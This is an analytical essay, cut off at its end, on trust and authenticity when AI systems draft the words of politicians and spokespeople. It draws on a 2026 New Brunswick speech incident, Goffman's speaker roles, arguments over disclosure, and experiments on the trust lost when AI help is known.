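# Trust and authenticity when AI writes the words of politicians, diplomats and spokespeople

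## What it means for a person to speak words an AI wrote

Politicians, diplomats and company spokespeople speak for other people, and their words can commit a party, a government or a firm. Few of them write everything they say. Aides, civil servants and speechwriters have long helped them, and since chatbots such as ChatGPT became widely available in late 2022, some of the help has come from AI systems, which can compose a whole speech in seconds. AI drafting means that an AI system composes all or a substantial part of a text that a person then delivers or signs. If nobody tells the audience, it is covert AI ghostwriting. People disagree about whether representatives may use AI drafting and what they owe their listeners if they do. Part of the disagreement is about how audiences react, which experiments can measure, and part comes from loose use of words such as "trust" and "authentic".

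### A speech in New Brunswick

On 9 June 2026 Bill Oliver, a Progressive Conservative member of the legislature of New Brunswick, in eastern Canada, gave a speech of about 34 minutes. It appears to have been about a government bill that, according to the radio station CKOM, would create an advocate for residents and small businesses at the province's energy regulator. About 20 minutes in, Oliver finished a sentence about the powers of advocacy offices and read straight on: "Here's a more natural, flowing version of that section". He went on to read that the new version sounded like a legislative speech rather than a list of short points, according to Daily Hive's *'Get this fossil out'* (2026), which printed the sentence in full. Six minutes later he read out a similar remark, then began another, "This section adds roughly", and stopped to excuse himself.

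These were a chatbot's replies to whoever had asked it for the text. Much of the coverage called them "prompts", but a prompt is the user's request. The timings come from *Incident 1607* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. The entry lists two such passages. The news agency La Presse Canadienne, in a story run by L'Écho de Laval (2026), counts three, probably because it includes the one that Oliver broke off. The agency watched the official recording and found that nobody else in the chamber seemed to notice or react.

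The speech attracted little notice for about six weeks, until a clip on Reddit's New Brunswick forum spread across the continent. CBC's *MLA under scrutiny after reading AI-written speech in New Brunswick Legislature* (2026) reported that Oliver issued a statement on 29 July admitting he had used AI to prepare the speech. He conceded that he had not reread the text carefully enough, but maintained that its substance reflected his own feelings.

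Colleagues reacted differently, according to Lowering the Bar's *How Many Times Do I Have to Tell You?*, a post on a legal-humour blog that drew on CBC's reporting. Glen Savoie, the party's interim leader, called it a human mistake and promised to work towards ensuring that "it's our voices that are heard" in the chamber. Megan Mitton, a Green member, objected to the drafting itself, saying members were there to represent people and "use our own brains and thoughts". Oliver was defending his sincerity, while Mitton was complaining about who had done the work, so both could be right.

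### Animator, author, principal

In the essay "Footing" (1979), the sociologist Erving Goffman argued that the word "speaker" covers three roles. The animator utters the words. The author chooses the sentiments and the wording. The principal is the person or body committed to what the words say. In ordinary conversation one person fills all three roles, but a court clerk who reads out a charge is only the animator, because a prosecutor wrote the charge and the state is the principal.

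Representatives routinely split the roles. When an ambassador reads a statement that officials in the capital drafted, the ambassador is the animator, the officials are the authors and the state is the principal. A minister who reads a speechwriter's text is the animator and also the principal, usually together with the government. Authorship is harder to assign because Goffman's author chooses both the sentiments and the words. The minister may decide what to argue and strike out lines that sound wrong, while the speechwriter finds the words. A good speechwriting arrangement leaves much of the choice of sentiments with the minister.

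People have spoken words written by others since antiquity, and the practice has long caused unease. In classical Athens, Lysias wrote speeches for litigants, whom the courts expected to plead their own cases, and Plato's *Phaedrus* mentions a politician who insulted him by calling him a "speechwriter". Tacitus records that when the young emperor Nero delivered a eulogy by Seneca in AD 54, older Romans remarked that Nero was the first ruler to need borrowed eloquence. George Washington's Farewell Address of 1796 grew out of drafts by James Madison and Alexander Hamilton. In 1921 Warren Harding's White House hired Judson Welliver as a "literary clerk", and historians usually count him as the first full-time presidential speechwriter. Audiences today know that politicians use speechwriters but rarely know which sentences the speechwriters wrote. AI drafting has to be judged against this practice,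 since it was never the norm for politicians to write their speeches alone.

When an AI system replaces the speechwriter, the animator stays the same. So does the principal, at least formally, because the legislature's record attributes the speech to Oliver and nobody can hold a chatbot to a position on energy regulation. The author changes. A speechwriter can explain why a sentence is there, can refuse to write it, and may lose a job over it. A chatbot produces wording from a request and patterns in its training text, and it won't be there to answer the opposition's questions. If the request set out a position in detail, the representative still chose the sentiments and delegated only the wording. If the request was one line long, nobody in the office chose the arguments until someone read the draft and decided to keep them. Reading the draft then has to replace the conversation that a minister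 and speechwriter used to have.

Oliver's slip suggests that he had not read the speech beforehand, or had read it too carelessly to catch a sentence that plainly did not belong. For a few seconds the chamber had an animator but no principal, because the chatbot's remark committed neither Oliver nor the party to anything. Someone who misses a line like that has probably not weighed the lines around it with much care either, whatever he feels about the bill. Human staff work can lead to the same accident. In New Hampshire in 1992, President George H. W. Bush told an audience "Message: I care", which most reporters took for a note from an aide's cue card. Politicians were reading out words they had not checked long before AI, but AI drafting makes this easier by supplying far more text than anyone had to think through.

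### How much the AI does

Researchers had a name for this kind of help, AI-mediated communication, before chatbots could write a passable speech. *AI-Mediated Communication*, a 2020 paper by Hancock, Naaman and Levy, defines it as communication between people in which a computational agent modifies, augments or generates messages on a communicator's behalf to serve some communicative goal. This excludes talking to a voice assistant such as Siri, which represents no other person, and the algorithms that rank a news feed. It includes a candidate's bot that chats with thousands of voters. Hancock, Naaman and Levy were thinking mainly of emails, text messages and online profiles. A speech delivered in a chamber stretches the definition a little, but it fits well enough if the "message" is the text on the lectern.

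Of the dimensions Hancock and colleagues use to classify such systems, magnitude and autonomy matter most for representatives. Magnitude is how much the AI changes, from a spelling correction to an entirely new message. Autonomy is how far it operates without the sender's supervision. The two can vary independently. A minister's office might have an AI system write a whole statement and then argue over every clause, which is high magnitude with low autonomy. Oliver's speech formally fit that description, since a person printed it and a person read it out, but there was so little supervision that in practice it was close to high autonomy.

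From here on, "principal" has Goffman's meaning, the person or organization that the words commit. Hancock and colleagues borrow the term from economics, where it means the party who delegates a task, so their principal is the human communicator who delegates to the AI. Both meanings refer to the same individual when a private person writes an email. They refer to different parties when a spokesperson writes for a company, because the spokesperson delegates the drafting but the statement commits the company.

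In practice, AI help with a text comes in roughly four degrees.

| Degree of help | What the representative's side brings | What the AI system produces |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | A finished text | Repairs to spelling, grammar and the occasional word |
| Rewriting | A complete draft | New sentences for the same points, perhaps shorter, warmer or more formal |
| Drafting from notes | A position, some facts, a list of points | The sentences, their order and often the reasoning that joins them |
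| Drafting from a one-line request | A topic and an occasion | Nearly everything, arguments included |

AI drafting, as defined above, covers the last two rows, and there is no sharp line between it and heavy rewriting. A single speech can pass through several of these stages, and the finished text rarely shows which. Oliver's speech is an example. The chatbot's mention of "a series of short points" suggests that he or an aide typed in notes and asked for prose, which is how Lowering the Bar reads it. But the chatbot could equally have written the short points itself in answer to an earlier request. The unfinished "This section adds roughly" looks like the start of a length estimate, so somebody may have asked for a longer speech. None of this shows who thought of the arguments.

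An audience told only that a politician "used AI" can't tell whether the AI corrected a comma or wrote a speech that no human planned. People probably accept some of these uses more readily than others. Hancock and colleagues observe that people widely accept AI help that improves clarity, such as automatic correction or translation, but that it is less clear how they will respond to AI help with presenting oneself. Much political speech is meant both to communicate clearly and to present the speaker.

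### Trust and authenticity

Trust in the speaker is roughly a judgement about whether they are honest, competent and well disposed towards the listener, while trust in the message is a judgement about whether it is accurate. The two often occur together, but a resident may believe a flood warning from a minister they consider dishonest, or admire a legislator and doubt the legislator's figures. AI drafting can damage either kind of trust. Chatbots sometimes invent facts, which is a reason to doubt the message even when the speaker is honest. And even when every sentence of a speech is true, the audience can think less of the speaker for not making the effort to write it.

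Both complaints appeared in the reaction to Oliver. *Canadian politician mindlessly reads AI-generated speech, prompt and all* (Beschizza, 2026) quotes the columnist Justin Ling, who called the speech's criticism of the bill "facile" and added that people would dislike chatbots doing politicians' thinking even if the output were better. The Reddit comments that Daily Hive reproduced were all about Oliver himself. One complained that high schools hold their pupils to a stricter standard, and none disputed what he had said about advocacy offices. A few comments picked by a news site are weak evidence of public opinion, but asking people in a survey only whether they believed the speech would have missed what angered these commenters.

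Hancock and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether AI help dilutes blame. In one experiment, people whose conversation about a shared task went badly held their partner less responsible when the messaging system had suggested replies. In other research, readers still blamed writers for spelling mistakes and did not blame the spellchecker. None of this research involved anyone who speaks for others. A representative can less easily shift the blame, because answering for the words is a large part of the job.

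"Authentic" is harder to define than "trust". It can mean that the speaker wrote the words, and Mitton's objection rests on this meaning. But a speech written by a human ghostwriter is no more authentic in this sense than one written by a chatbot, so anyone who objects to AI on these grounds has to explain why the human ghostwriter was acceptable.

It can also mean that the words match what the speaker believes or feels. This was Oliver's defence, and people can mean words they didn't write, as couples who repeat wedding vows from a prayer book usually do. But while someone who already has a view can check the words against it, someone who receives three fluent paragraphs and finds nothing to object to may sincerely report agreeing with them without having held the view before. Having an AI draft from a one-line request makes the second case more likely, and an outsider has almost no way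 to tell the two apart.

Finally, a speaker may be authentic in the sense of taking responsibility for the words, which means answering questions about them, accepting that others will quote them later, and facing the consequences. The speaker accepts the role of Goffman's principal, either personally or for the institution. The speaker need not be sincere. A diplomat can deliver a protest she privately thinks foolish, and the other government will rightly treat it as her state's position. AI drafting need not weaken this kind of authenticity if someone with authority has read the text and will take responsibility for it.

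### Disclosure, exposure and suspicion

How an audience judges AI help depends on how it learns about that help. One way is disclosure, in which the sender or a label tells the audience. CTV News reported that when the Conservative Party of Canada released an AI-generated video advertisement, the party put the words "AI generated" in a corner of the screen and said that the caption also disclosed the AI use. A speech has no similar place for a label, so disclosure would have to come from the speaker or appear in the published text.

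Exposure means that someone other than the sender reveals the AI use. Reddit users exposed Oliver, although he had supplied the evidence himself by reading it into the record. He confirmed the AI use in a statement seven weeks after the speech, which was too late to count as disclosure because people already knew.

An audience is suspicious when it thinks AI may have helped but has heard nothing definite. Mitton voiced this suspicion about other legislators, saying she had noticed "lots of examples" of speeches that sounded AI-written. If the suspicion is wrong, it harms someone who wrote every word. Suspicion can also force a politician to respond. Unpublished's *NDP leadership candidate apologizes for using AI to respond to Reddit questions* (2026) recounts that in January 2026 a Reddit user told Tony McQuail, a candidate to lead Canada's New Democratic Party, that a rival named Ashton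 had posted answers "generated by AI". Ashton apologised for using AI. McQuail, evidently not embarrassed about being edited, replied that he typed his own answers and that his campaign manager, "who is also human", edited them.

These distinctions matter because writers often cite an experiment on one condition as evidence about another. In a common design, researchers show two groups the same message and tell one of them that AI helped to write it. The difference in trust or liking between the groups is the disclosure penalty. It doesn't measure how covert AI ghostwriting affects trust in a sender whom nobody suspects. In Oliver's case, it apparently had no effect for six weeks. Nor does it measure the effect of exposure, when the audience learns both that AI helped and that the sender didn't say so, and may resent the silence more. Even careful authors conflate these conditions in passing.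 Hancock and colleagues summarise a study of Airbnb host profiles as showing that trust can fall for profiles "suspected or labeled as AI", which covers both a reader's guess and a notice on the page. A politician deciding whether to mention the chatbot needs separate estimates for suspicion and disclosure.

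## Three views: disclose it, treat it as speechwriting, or keep AI out

People who argue about AI drafting in politics mostly take one of three positions. Some want representatives to tell the audience when AI helped. Others think using a chatbot is like using a speechwriter and needs no disclosure, provided that the principal accepts the words and answers for them. Others would keep AI out of certain messages even if its use were disclosed. The same person can apply different positions to different messages. A minister could write condolence letters by hand, disclose AI help in a published report and say nothing about who drafted a speech on road maintenance.

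In September 2026, Canadian MPs disagreed about using AI in the House of Commons after *The Economist* reported that an AI-text detector, which estimates from wording whether AI wrote a text, had flagged as much as a fifth of what members said there. According to CityNews' *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons* (2026), the Liberal Greg Fergus thought AI was a poor tool for people who are supposed to represent their constituents. In Wilson's *Should MPs be using AI in the House of Commons?* (2026), the Conservative Sandra Cobena supposed that "everybody's using" it and said her party expected responsible use. Ben Carr, a Liberal, saw no harm in using AI to organize ideas but called having it write an entire speech "somewhat problematic". None of the MPs Wilson quotes proposed telling voters when they use AI.

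### Disclose it

Voters listen to a speech partly to learn about a policy and partly to judge the speaker, and knowing how the text was written helps with both. Chatbots can state falsehoods fluently, so a listener who knows that one drafted a statement has a reason to check its figures. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues made this argument about scholarly writing in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023). They wrote that people vetting a text need to take extra care over machine-generated passages and can do so only if they know the text contains some.

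Another complaint is that legislators who don't disclose their use of a chatbot exploit their listeners' probable belief that the legislator or an aide chose the words. Critics made much the same charge against human ghostwriters. *The ethics of speechwriting in the contemporary practice of the profession* (Świątczak-Wasilewska, 2024) recounts that the American communication scholar Ernest Bormann called ghostwriting "unethical and deceitful" in 1961. He argued that audiences judge a speaker's character and ability from the speech, so borrowed words mislead them. The usual defence is that audiences know about speechwriters and allow for them. Listeners can't make the same allowance for a chatbot unless they know, or at least assume, that politicians use one.

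Concealing the use of AI can also damage people who had no part in it. In March 2026 Hannah Blythyn, who then chaired the standards committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, led a debate on public cynicism and the complaint that politicians are all the same. Blythyn called for guidelines on members' use of AI and said "we should be upfront and open about its application", according to the official record, *Y Cyfarfod Llawn*. Blythyn asked where members would draw the line, and whether they would let chatbots stand in for them at advice sessions for constituents or contribute in committee. Blythyn thought that drifting into the technology without deciding would risk eroding trust further. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of national parliaments, also lists transparency among the principles in its 2024 guidelines on AI.

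In June 2025, the Senedd's presiding officer, Elin Jones, told members that she had started a private game of working out which of their speeches AI had generated. Her remark illustrates the harm, because members who write every word themselves also come under suspicion and have no easy way to clear themselves.

Joe Allen, who writes a newsletter on Welsh politics, ran samples of Senedd speeches through a detector and found signs of AI in all the major parties. In *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Lies* (2026), he proposes that politicians disclose how they use it. His first rule is that they should not pretend. He was scathing about an MP whose speeches the detector had flagged and who denied using AI, but admitted that the office had a running joke about AI-like habits of style. The denial may have been true, since detectors make mistakes. Allen wants every member's office to file a statement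 of how it uses AI: not at all, for research but not speeches, as an editor, or for everything. The Senedd would publish the statements next to members' financial interests, and members would update them every few months.

Unlike a notice on each speech, this scheme doesn't interrupt anyone, and it distinguishes an office that uses AI to check its grammar from one that has AI write whole speeches. But it doesn't help a listener weigh a particular speech, which was the original reason for disclosure. It would also be hard to enforce, because a member's chatbot history sits in a private account, whereas journalists can find an undeclared directorship in a company register. Canada already has an informal example. Wilson reports an assurance from the Prime Minister's Office that nobody there, including the prime minister, has AI write statements or answers for the House, though outsiders have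 no way to check this.

The most serious objection to requiring disclosure of AI help is that hardly anyone expects speakers to disclose human help. Allen partly concedes this, observing that before ChatGPT many members read out whatever a busy researcher had printed for them. Politicians would not welcome a rule that required them to disclose both. Świątczak-Wasilewska cites Jerry Tarver, an American teacher of speechwriting, who in 1983 imagined a speaker closing with thanks to the speechwriter and judged that this would badly weaken most speeches. If Tarver was right, disclosure weakens a speech partly by reminding people that the speaker had help, whether from a person or from AI.

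Porsdam Mann and colleagues accept the demand for consistency. They recommend that writers acknowledge any substantial contribution from AI, as they would from a person, but see no need to mention help with a title or with shortening a sentence. They followed this standard themselves, declaring that ChatGPT had produced a brainstorming document for their article and attaching the details. But a parliamentary debate has no author list or acknowledgements, as a scholarly journal does. In politics, the same standard would oblige leaders to credit their speechwriters.

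Few advocates of disclosure want to go that far, so they need a reason to single out AI. Their best one is that the public has had a century to get used to speechwriters and only a few years to get used to chatbots. That reason will weaken with time. If voters come to share Cobena's belief that everybody uses AI, saying nothing will mislead very few of them, and members who still write their own speeches will have the most to gain from declaring it.

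### Treat it as speechwriting

Świątczak-Wasilewska put Bormann's charge to twenty professional speechwriters, most of whom wrote for governments, including prime ministers' offices in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands. Most rejected it, and a writer for a British prime minister called it "ridiculous". Several compared themselves to other specialists. One American who wrote for business leaders told sceptics that they wouldn't take out their own gall bladder either. A writer for the vice-chancellor of Cambridge University answered more carefully that nobody should deliver a speech they don't entirely endorse, and that if they do endorse it, there is no deception.

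The speechwriters were volunteers whom Świątczak-Wasilewska reached through the profession's conferences, and they were judging their own trade. Their answers are good evidence of how speechwriters justify their work, but poor evidence that audiences agree. Their argument doesn't depend on their authority, though. They think a speaker owes the audience what Goffman calls a principal, someone committed to what the words say, but not any particular author. If a minister promises a hospital, voters can hold the minister to it whether a person or an AI wrote the speech.

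Schneier on Security's *Defending against AI Lobbyists* applies similar reasoning to members of the public who write to lawmakers. It argues that if a text "conforms to the intent of a real person", it shouldn't matter whether an AI or a human assistant helped to write it, and that trying to screen out AI text would also shut out people who use AI to express or translate their thoughts. The comparison with politicians is imperfect, because these citizens speak only for themselves. Voters elect a representative partly to form intentions on their behalf, and they may care how the representative forms them.

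This position appeals to people largely because it seems fair. A president has a staff of writers, while a town councillor or an independent member may have one part-time aide or none. A cheap chatbot gives the councillor some of the same help. It also helps a diplomat drafting in a third language, or a French-speaking legislator who has to address an English-speaking chamber. If only AI help required a notice, the councillor would have to publish one for a speech that the president's staff could write without any notice. And because nobody can easily check for AI use, the rule would mainly burden those who were honest about it.

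Critics of human ghostwriting never accepted the precedent. When the Republican vice-presidential candidate Sarah Palin gave a convention speech in 2008 that Matthew Scully had written, the English professor David McGrath compared the practice in *The Washington Post* to buying college term papers. Ragan's *Are speechwriters duping voters?*, a communications trade article, replied mainly with mockery, asking whether America would next discover that politicians don't direct their own commercials. McGrath's comparison fits a convention speech better than a legislative debate. A teacher sets an essay to find out what the student can do, and voters at a party convention are judging a candidate in much the same way. A debate on an energy bill is supposed to improve or defeat the bill, and a good argument serves that purpose whoever thought of it.

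Some commentators accept ghostwritten speeches but object to ghostwritten articles. The American Conservative's *The Ethics of Ghostwriting* reports the journalist Dan Gillmor's complaint that newspapers behave irresponsibly when they print opinion pieces under the names of politicians who didn't write them. Pro Rhetoric's *Is there an ethical distinction between ghostwriting and speechwriting?* reprints a passage by the media critic Dan Kennedy, who thought that having to speak the words "changes the equation" because a candidate might never even see an article that appears under their name.

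Kennedy assumed that people pay attention to what they say aloud. Oliver read for more than half an hour and didn't stop at a sentence addressed to whoever had typed the request. So saying the words can't be enough to adopt them. To adopt a draft, a representative has to read it beforehand, change what is wrong and be ready to defend the rest, and the audience sees almost none of this. Defenders of the speechwriting view can answer that members who skip this work will be exposed when an opponent or a reporter questions them about an argument they never considered. But that depends on somebody asking, and in New Brunswick, as far as the recording shows, nobody in the chamber noticed anything to ask about.

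### How far a chatbot resembles an aide

The appeal to precedent also depends on a chatbot being enough like the speechwriters it replaces. The best speechwriters know the speaker well. A writer for a Swedish prime minister told Świątczak-Wasilewska that hours of conversation had taught him what the prime minister wanted to say and how. In *Ghosting Authenticity*, Bruss describes capturing a client's voice as characterization and traces it to ancient rhetoric, in which writers composed words to suit a given character. Talking with a speechwriter can also change what the speaker thinks. John F. Kennedy called his speechwriter Ted Sorensen "my intellectual blood bank", according to a Fortune commentary on ChatGPT and speechwriting (2023), which argues that good writing demands good thinking.

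Few politicians have a speechwriter as close to them as Ted Sorensen was to John F. Kennedy. Świątczak-Wasilewska cites research finding that White House speechwriters since Lyndon Johnson's presidency have often had weak ties to the president and to policy decisions. One of her respondents, who wrote for the Canadian government, said that the approval process often edits out the authenticity. Smith (2026) reports in *MPs increasingly relying on digital asbestos* that MPs in Ottawa rely on talking points from their leaders' offices, and that backbenchers can get speeches on some bills from civil servants. A chatbot given a member's old speeches might well imitate that member's voice better than an official who has never met them. It can also interview the user before drafting, but only if the user asks it to.

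An aide can object, too. In its 2020 code of ethics, the Professional Speechwriters Association expects members to be willing to speak "truth to power". In politics, this rarely extends to refusing an assignment. Most of the political speechwriters in the survey accepted that they would sometimes write what they didn't believe, and one who worked for a Dutch prime minister had done so "a million times". The firmest refusals came from Americans in business, who named tobacco companies and anti-abortion groups among the clients they would turn down. Political aides more often warn that a figure is wrong or that a joke will offend. A chatbot can give such warnings too, but a politician can delete them without anyone else knowing, whereas an aide remembers a warning that was ignored and may mention it to others.

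The speechwriting view is strong on accountability. An aide answers to the politician and only very rarely to the public. Voters who dislike a speech blame the person who gave it, and replacing the aide with software doesn't change that.

Another difference is whose interests the drafter serves. Some of Świątczak-Wasilewska's respondents, though confident in speechwriting, thought it wrong for a speaker to deliver a text written by lobbyists or sponsors, since this could compromise the speaker's independence. Justin Ling, the columnist who had called Oliver's case against the bill facile, raised a similar worry about AI companies in the Toronto Star (2026), in a column that the Russian state outlet InoSMI republished in translation. He asked Canadians to be much warier of the American firms that own the chatbots and of the political ties of the people who run them. Ling gave no evidence that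 chatbots slant speeches in their makers' favour, and it is hard to see why they would on an energy bill, though a bill to regulate AI would create a clear conflict of interest.

A chatbot looks more like the official who sends a backbencher a script than like Sorensen. Anyone who accepts such scripts has little basis for objecting to AI in routine speeches. Smith finds the scripts "absolutely scandalous" and so can object to AI as well.

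### Keep AI out of some messages

In an apology, a condolence or a personal pledge, the words do more than convey information. The philosopher J. L. Austin discussed such utterances in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962). To say "I apologize" in the right circumstances is to apologize. Austin noticed that these acts can go wrong in two ways. If a man who is already married goes through a second wedding, the act misfires and no marriage takes place. If he promises something he doesn't intend to do, he has still promised, but he has abused the procedure.

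In *Speech Acts* (1969), John Searle generalized the point about abuse into what he called the sincerity condition. Each kind of speech act expresses a state of mind, and a speaker performs it sincerely only if they are in that state. A sincere promise requires an intention to do what is promised, and sincere thanks require gratitude. Searle later classed apologies and condolences as acts whose whole point is to express such a state, whereas the point of a promise is to commit the speaker to doing something.

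The sincerity condition for an apology requires the person apologizing to feel regret, but it doesn't specify who writes the words. A minister who is truly sorry can therefore sign a chatbot's draft and apologize sincerely, although the chatbot regrets nothing. An apology made without regret fails the condition even if the minister laboured over every line. Austin also warned against treating a promise as the outward sign of some inner act, since this would give insincere people an excuse. He sided with the old saying that "our word is our bond".

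Those who want AI kept out therefore need another premise, most plausibly that composing the message is part of what the speaker gives. To apologize well, people have to work out what they did and to whom, and they often do this while writing. Someone who skips the writing may be sorry in a general way without having understood the harm. *Fortune* quotes Joan Didion saying that she didn't know what she thought until she wrote it down, and Allen counts the loss of this discipline among the obvious arguments against AI speeches. In a condolence letter, the time spent matters even more than the thought. A bereaved family learns almost nothing from the letter except that someone spent a while thinking about them, which isn't true if a chatbot produced it in ten seconds.

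By this reasoning, AI drafting matters less for pledges than for apologies. A candidate who promises to vote against a tax is bound by that promise whoever or whatever wrote it, and voters can check the vote. An AI-drafted pledge is worrying mainly if the candidate hasn't thought about how to keep it.

The hardest objection to keeping AI out is that leaders already leave much of this writing to others. Lawyers and officials write most government apologies, foreign ministries send condolences by formula, and hardly anyone imagines that a prime minister wrote the telegram. If staff may write these things, it is not obvious what is lost when AI does. A defender can reply that staff who write to a bereaved family at least read about the person who died, so someone made an effort on the leader's behalf. That reply fails when the staff only filled in a template. The effort also matters less when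 the audience mostly wants information. After a chemical spill, residents want to know what leaked, who was at fault and what the company will pay, and a chatbot that helps to explain this clearly may be useful to them. The case for keeping AI out is strongest when representatives speak personally, as in a letter to a constituent whose child has died or an apology for their own misconduct.

Other critics would keep AI out of ordinary speeches as well as apologies. The Conservative MP Luc Berthold, talking about such speeches, told reporters that Quebecers "have a lot of emotion, and AI doesn't have any". *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* recounts that in Britain the Conservative MP Tom Tugendhat criticized colleagues who used ChatGPT to draft speeches and warned against outsourcing their judgement to machines. Members who chose their own argument and used AI only to improve their sentences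 could fairly say that they had kept their judgement.

The Critic's *Politicians — stop using AI!* objects to AI in social media posts. It describes councillors and assembly members in Northern Ireland who used to write tersely or barely coherently and now publish long, polished statements. It argues that voters are entitled to trust that the people they elect have the qualities their posts imply. The article likens AI help to the small print on British political advertising, which names whoever promoted the material and on whose behalf. But the small print identifies who is responsible for a message, roughly Goffman's principal, but not who wrote it, so it fits the speechwriting view better than the article's own. The objection also raises a fairness problem, since some people who write badly because of dyslexia, poor schooling or a second language are still good at casework and negotiation.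 For them, polished prose hides a weakness that may have little to do with the job.

The *Critic* article seems right that people hold politicians to a special standard. Wilson reports polling for *The Economist* in which British voters "strenuously disapprove" of politicians who use AI to write, though they are happy for marketers, assistants and even teachers to do so. The poll, as Wilson describes it, doesn't separate condolences from budget speeches, so it doesn't show which messages to protect.

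Ling and Smith want legislatures to stop members from reading out prepared speeches, though Ling would allow a few notes. Ling's deeper worry is that voters may wonder why they need a politician if a chatbot can do the politician's work. He gave ChatGPT the New Brunswick bill, asked for a speech against it in Oliver's style and got something strikingly similar. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because he had asked for the resemblance. Smith thinks Canada's Parliament should have banned prepared speeches decades ago, and points to a 1956 Speaker's ruling that permitted them only for certain uses.

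A ban on reading speeches in the chamber is attractive because it needs no AI detector, since everyone present can see whether a member is reading. It also answers the complaint about double standards by treating human and AI ghostwriters alike. But it would be hardest on members who speak haltingly or in a second language, many of whom supporters of the speechwriting view hope AI will help. Members could still memorize a chatbot's text or speak from its notes, and the ban would not cover letters, posts and written statements.

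### Credit and blame

Porsdam Mann and colleagues give a different reason for treating some messages as special, based on ordinary ideas about responsibility. People can deserve blame for a bad outcome they didn't intend if they were reckless or negligent, but they deserve credit for a good outcome only if they put in effort, showed some talent or made some sacrifice. Someone who publishes AI text can easily meet the conditions for blame but not those for credit. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay, for instance, deserves little praise if it is good but may deserve full blame if it contains a libel.

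Representatives therefore have more to lose than to gain from AI drafting. A legislator who reads out an invented statistic gets the blame, as Oliver did for his carelessness, but one who reads out a chatbot's moving tribute deserves little of the admiration. How much this matters depends on the message. Nobody expects admiration for a road closure notice, so using AI does the sender no harm unless the dates are wrong. With an apology or a eulogy, much of what the speaker hopes to gain is recognition for having taken trouble. A rough test for where to keep AI out is how much the speaker hopes for that recognition, and applying it doesn't require anyone to settle what the speaker felt.

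The test has limits. Porsdam Mann and colleagues wrote about the credit people deserve, mainly in scholarship and education, and audiences may give credit differently. Kennedy still gets the credit for lines Sorensen helped to write. Politicians can also earn credit for things other than prose. A minister who announces the closure of a popular hospital, knowing that it may lead to defeat at the next election, makes a sacrifice even if a chatbot wrote every sentence, and so could deserve credit by the article's criteria.

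All three camps can use the asymmetry. It supports the speechwriting camp's claim that whoever delivers the words must answer for them. It also strengthens the case for disclosure, because an audience that doesn't know about the AI may give the speaker undeserved credit.

### The facts on which the views depend

Evidence can't settle the whole dispute. Some people think listeners have a right to know about AI help even if knowing would change nothing for them, and no experiment could prove them wrong. But much of what each side says depends on facts.

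The size of the disclosure penalty matters most to the dispute between the disclosure and speechwriting views. If trust falls only slightly when a politician admits to AI help, the complaint that notices punish the honest is weak. If it falls a lot, politicians have a strong reason to keep quiet, and a voluntary scheme like Allen's will probably attract mainly those with little to declare.

Why listeners penalize AI use affects which messages to protect. If they mind AI because it suggests that the speaker made no effort, they should mind it most in condolences and apologies, and a politician might soften the reaction by explaining how much of the work was human. If they simply dislike AI, the penalty could appear in every kind of message and fade as AI becomes ordinary.

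People also disagree about whether anyone notices covert AI ghostwriting. A writer in The Critic says that "the majority of the electorate simply cannot tell the difference" but also that young people see through it. If most listeners can't tell, a politician who keeps quiet risks little until someone exposes the AI use, which strengthens the argument that silence exploits an assumption. If listeners often suspect AI and often guess wrong, they will distrust some speakers who didn't use it because others did.

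Defenders of the speechwriting view assume that the finished text still conveys what the principal meant. But even when the principal reads every line, AI drafting might slightly shift the tone or position, or make the principal seem warmer or more capable than they are, in ways that a busy person approving a draft wouldn't catch.

Finally, disclosure rules are worth having only if they change what people do. They rely on honest reports or on some way of catching false ones, and Smith doubts that detectors are accurate enough. Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* reports that researchers in Sweden and Scotland found AI-assisted text in a growing number of British and Swedish parliamentary motions, and that the members who signed these motions had not disclosed it.

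## How much trust a sender loses when AI help is known

Most experiments on disclosing AI help ask people to rate a stranger after reading something the stranger supposedly wrote. Trust usually falls when readers learn of AI help, but the drop ranges from nothing measurable to more than a point on a seven-point scale. The size of the drop seems to depend largely on how much of the text readers think the AI wrote and on how they learn that AI was used.

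### Airbnb hosts in a mixed crowd

The first of these experiments predate ChatGPT. In the Airbnb study mentioned earlier, Jakesch, Hancock and colleagues (2019) recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and asked them to judge hosts from short profiles. The hosts had written all the profiles themselves. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, whether each host kept a clean and safe home, would care about a guest's needs and would not cheat the guest. The researchers averaged the three scores to measure trust.

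In the first experiment, 389 people rated ten host profiles. One group believed the hosts had written them. The other group watched a ten-second video of an invented AI system turning a Facebook page into a profile, and saw a label on every profile as a reminder. Average trust was 66.64 in both groups.

In the second experiment, about 200 new participants were told that AI had written some of the ten profiles and hosts had written the others, but not which were which. Before rating a host, participants guessed who wrote the profile on a six-step scale from "definitely human" to "definitely AI". Trust ratings were 2.5 points lower for each step towards AI among profiles that people generally found trustworthy, and less than one point lower among the less trustworthy ones. This alone doesn't prove that suspicion lowers trust, because someone who dislikes a host for another reason may also be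 quicker to think AI wrote the profile.

A third experiment dealt with this problem by using 30 new profiles, half of which earlier raters had found AI-like. A control group believed that hosts had written everything, while three other groups expected a mixture of human and AI writing. Compared with the control group, the AI-like profiles lost 3.1 points against the human-like ones when they carried no label, 4.4 points when a label called them generated, and 5.0 points when participants had to guess the source first. The loss without labels is the least certain of the three. The loss with labels, the disclosure penalty itself, is small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely ratings spread.

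Jakesch and colleagues called this pattern the Replicant Effect, after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*. When AI had supposedly written every profile, its use did not distinguish one host from another, so participants went by the same details they would have looked for in human writing. In a mixed set, AI use seemed to help tell one kind of host from another. Clearly labelled profiles lost trust too, so uncertainty about the source can't explain the loss. It may also matter that in the first experiment the website supplied the AI system to every host, so using it was no evidence of anyone's character. In a mixed set, some hosts had apparently made the effort to write and others hadn't. One participant called AI profiles "a bit lazy" and wondered what else such a host would be lazy about.

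Parliaments currently mix human and AI writing, as does Amazon's bookshop, where suspicion can attach to any title, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026). The first experiment suggests that if every politician used AI and everyone knew it, each would lose little trust. But its participants had no human-written profiles to compare with the supposedly AI-written ones. Voters, by contrast, will remember politicians who spoke before chatbots existed, and some members will probably keep writing their own speeches and say so.

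### Professors, designers and investment firms

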